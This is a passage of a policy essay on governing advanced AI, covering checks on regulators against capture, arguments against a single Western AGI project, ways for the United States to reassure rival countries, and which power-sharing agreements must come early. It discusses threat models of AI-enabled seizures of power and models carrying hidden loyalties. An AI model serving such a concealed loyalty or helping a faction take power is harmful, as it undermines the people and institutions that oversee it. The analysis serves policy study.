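
If some limits need a central enforcer, which Carlsmith fears could concentrate power, the enforcer's design matters as much as the limits. Lawmakers could start by splitting oversight among several regulators. Suppose a would-be ruler has a 10 percent chance of capturing any one regulator, and each regulator has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system. If three independent regulators must all approve a system, the chance that he captures all three is 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one wrongly rejects a safe system is 27 percent. If only two of the three must approve, the chances of capture and wrongful rejection are both 2.8 percent, so wrongful rejection becomes much rarer but capture becomes more likely.

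This works only if the regulators are independent. If one president appoints all three, the chance of capturing them all may still be close to 10 percent. Forethought recommends that legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations all oversee any centralised AI project, and the same arrangement would suit a regulator. A president would find it much harder to replace all of these overseers.

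The people who approve AI systems should not also own or run them. The United States learned this from nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. An AI regulator that trained its own models could delay everyone else's and keep the strongest AI for itself. A regulator would still need strong AI to test companies' systems, but it could use the companies' own AI under supervision, without holding copies.

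A sunset clause would end the regulator's powers on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed them. This would make it harder for temporary powers to become permanent, but if every limit on companies ended on the same day, they might prepare for months and then race. Lawmakers could instead let the regulator's emergency powers expire but relax the limits in steps. The lasting safeguard that Raemon considers necessary could not have an expiry date, which makes it much harder to trust anyone with it.

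Finally, the regulator should publish its decisions and the reasons for them. If it took 30 days to approve the president's favourite company and 300 to approve a rival, journalists and judges could ask why. The regulator could keep the companies' technical methods secret, although this would make some decisions harder for outsiders to check.

These safeguards lower the danger of a seizure of power without adding competitors. But they take time to create, and a ruler who controlled the army could ignore them, so they work best when other institutions still have enough power to defend them.

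### Should there be just one project?

Some people want to merge all Western developers into a single project to build AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that the effects are very uncertain but that merging is probably harmful, because it would concentrate power.

The main argument for a single project is that Western companies would stop racing one another. The project might also be easier to protect from spies. Pooling computing power might give it a longer lead over China, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

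Each of these advantages is doubtful. Regulation could also reduce racing, and competitors have reasons to expose one another's unsafe systems. China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal Western models. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

The danger to the balance of power is clearer. Hardly anyone outside the project would have the expertise to find a hidden loyalty, and the project would have no competitors forcing it to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the US government than several companies would.

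A well-designed project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. The law could also bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Forethought points out that the project would share its AI only because a policy required it to, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive. Once the project was powerful enough, it could ignore the policy.

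Merging AI developers into a single project would do little to stop gradual disempowerment, because the banks, retailers and armies that use AI would still compete. If many companies sold the project's models, employers could replace staff as easily as before. If the project kept its models to itself, people might keep their jobs for longer, but the project would have far better AI than everyone else. A single project would therefore increase the risk of a seizure of power while reducing the risk of gradual disempowerment only slightly, if at all.

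Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores an AGI project run by several governments. On Forethought's podcast, Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discussed modelling it on Intelsat, an organisation through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites. Governments in such a project could watch one another, so the project might be harder for one leader to capture. But they considered whether the first developer of AGI could become a world government in practice, and having several members would not remove that danger.

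### Reassuring rival countries

A government that fears losing an AI race is likely to cut its audits short and rush to deploy AI weapons. It might even attack the leader before the leader becomes too strong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could.

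A country can promise not to attack whatever its intentions, so a promise alone shows little. Spending a large sum to show good intentions doesn't help much either, because an aggressive country has at least as much to gain from avoiding an early attack by a rival and would pay the same sum. With a better signal, a country loses something only if it breaks its word. The United States could, for instance, put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

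Losing a trillion dollars' worth of chips might still not deter a country from breaking its promise if AI had made it ten times as rich and it expected to dominate the world. Future leaders might also be more aggressive than those who made the promise. A rival would therefore want proof that American AI could not help with an attack. Patell and Guest expect providing it to be very difficult, because inspectors would have to check the known models without learning their secrets and make sure there were no hidden ones.

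But rivals may not need complete reassurance. They don't know whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it first, or whether it would abuse that power. Patell and Guest think several modest measures together might be enough to prevent an attack, at least until the rivals catch up.

One such measure is to give the US Congress more control over the use of force. Presidents have sometimes ordered limited strikes without asking Congress first. A 2014 reform bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Patell and Guest suggest consulting Congress before any first strike and ending exceptions that let the defence secretary limit what Congress learns about secret AI weapons.

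Reassurance between rival countries could also reduce the risk of a coup. A president who can't hide AI weapons from Congress would find it harder to build a secret force for use at home. If countries feared one another less, they would have less reason to take human officers out of military decisions. Reassurance could therefore reduce both risks, though it would not help with competition between companies. It could be useful at any pace, but a slow transition would give rivals more time to judge whether the promises were sincere.

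### Which agreements can't wait

Some problems can wait until AI can help with them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. Agreements to share power have to come earlier, because a country will have little reason to sign one once it knows it has won. Forethought argues that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything.

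A simple model shows how the opportunity shrinks. Suppose two countries race, the winner takes everything, and each values a share s of the world's resources at √s, so that every extra bit matters less. A country with a chance p of winning would then accept a guaranteed share of p² instead of racing, and its rival would accept (1 − p)². The amount left for them to bargain over is:

Gain from a deal = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

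If the race is even, this is half of everything. It falls to 32 percent if one side has an 80 percent chance of winning, to about 10 percent if it has a 95 percent chance, and to zero if it is certain to win. The model assumes the winner will keep its promise. Patell and Guest try to solve the problem of ensuring that it does.

The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly everyone might now agree that no small group should be able to take over the government, but anyone who later expects to be in that group will have less reason to. Rules against AI-enabled coups, limits on who commands military AI, and shared access to strong models should therefore come first. Protections against gradual disempowerment are also urgent where people have to win them through their bargaining power as workers.

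Other work has to start early because it is slow. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and AI may not speed this up much. Voters usually can't replace a politician mid-term, so whoever holds office when the transition speeds up may stay there throughout. For other problems, governments can work out the details later if they keep their options open now. For example, they could agree not to send spacecraft to settle other star systems until AI has helped people decide how to govern them.

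### What is in force in late 2026

Few of these measures have legal force. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House is voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The heads of other companies supported Amodei's call for embedded evaluators, but Congress had not made such evaluators compulsory by the end of November.

State laws go a little further. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. But it doesn't require them to hire independent auditors, and it doesn't address hidden loyalties. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers large developers, takes effect in January 2027.

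Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, exempts military AI and restricts the use of AI in Europe without stopping anyone from developing superintelligence. The United States briefly required companies to report very large training runs, but the government has since withdrawn the rule.

| Measure | Risk of a seizure of power | Risk of gradual disempowerment | Needs a slow pace? | Status in late 2026 |
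|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI for courts, legislatures and auditors | Lower | Little change; public release may raise it | No, but needs early preparation | Mostly up to companies |
| Rules and audits against coups | Lower | Little change, but lower with a ban on autonomous weapons at home | No, but needs better audit methods | Mostly voluntary |
| Transparency about internal models | Lower | Slightly lower | Works better with one | Partly law in California |
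| Human oversight rules and taxes on AI | Little change at home; higher with a powerful world enforcer | Lower for a time | Yes, mostly | Few binding rules |
| Broad ownership of AI | Lower if citizens control it; higher if a minister does | Lower | No, but must start early | Not adopted |
| AI tools for citizens and legislatures | Lower | Lower if people keep their own judgement | Works better with one | In early use |
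| Defensive technology | Lower | Little change; may raise it by speeding up AI's spread | No | In use, but patchy |
| Limits on autonomous general AI | Lower, unless someone captures the enforcer | Much lower if the limits hold | Creates one | Not adopted |
| Safeguards on the enforcer | Lower | Little change | Works better with one | No such enforcer exists |
| A single Western project | Higher | Little change | No | Not adopted |
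| Reassuring rival countries | Lower | Slightly lower | Works better with one | Mostly proposals |
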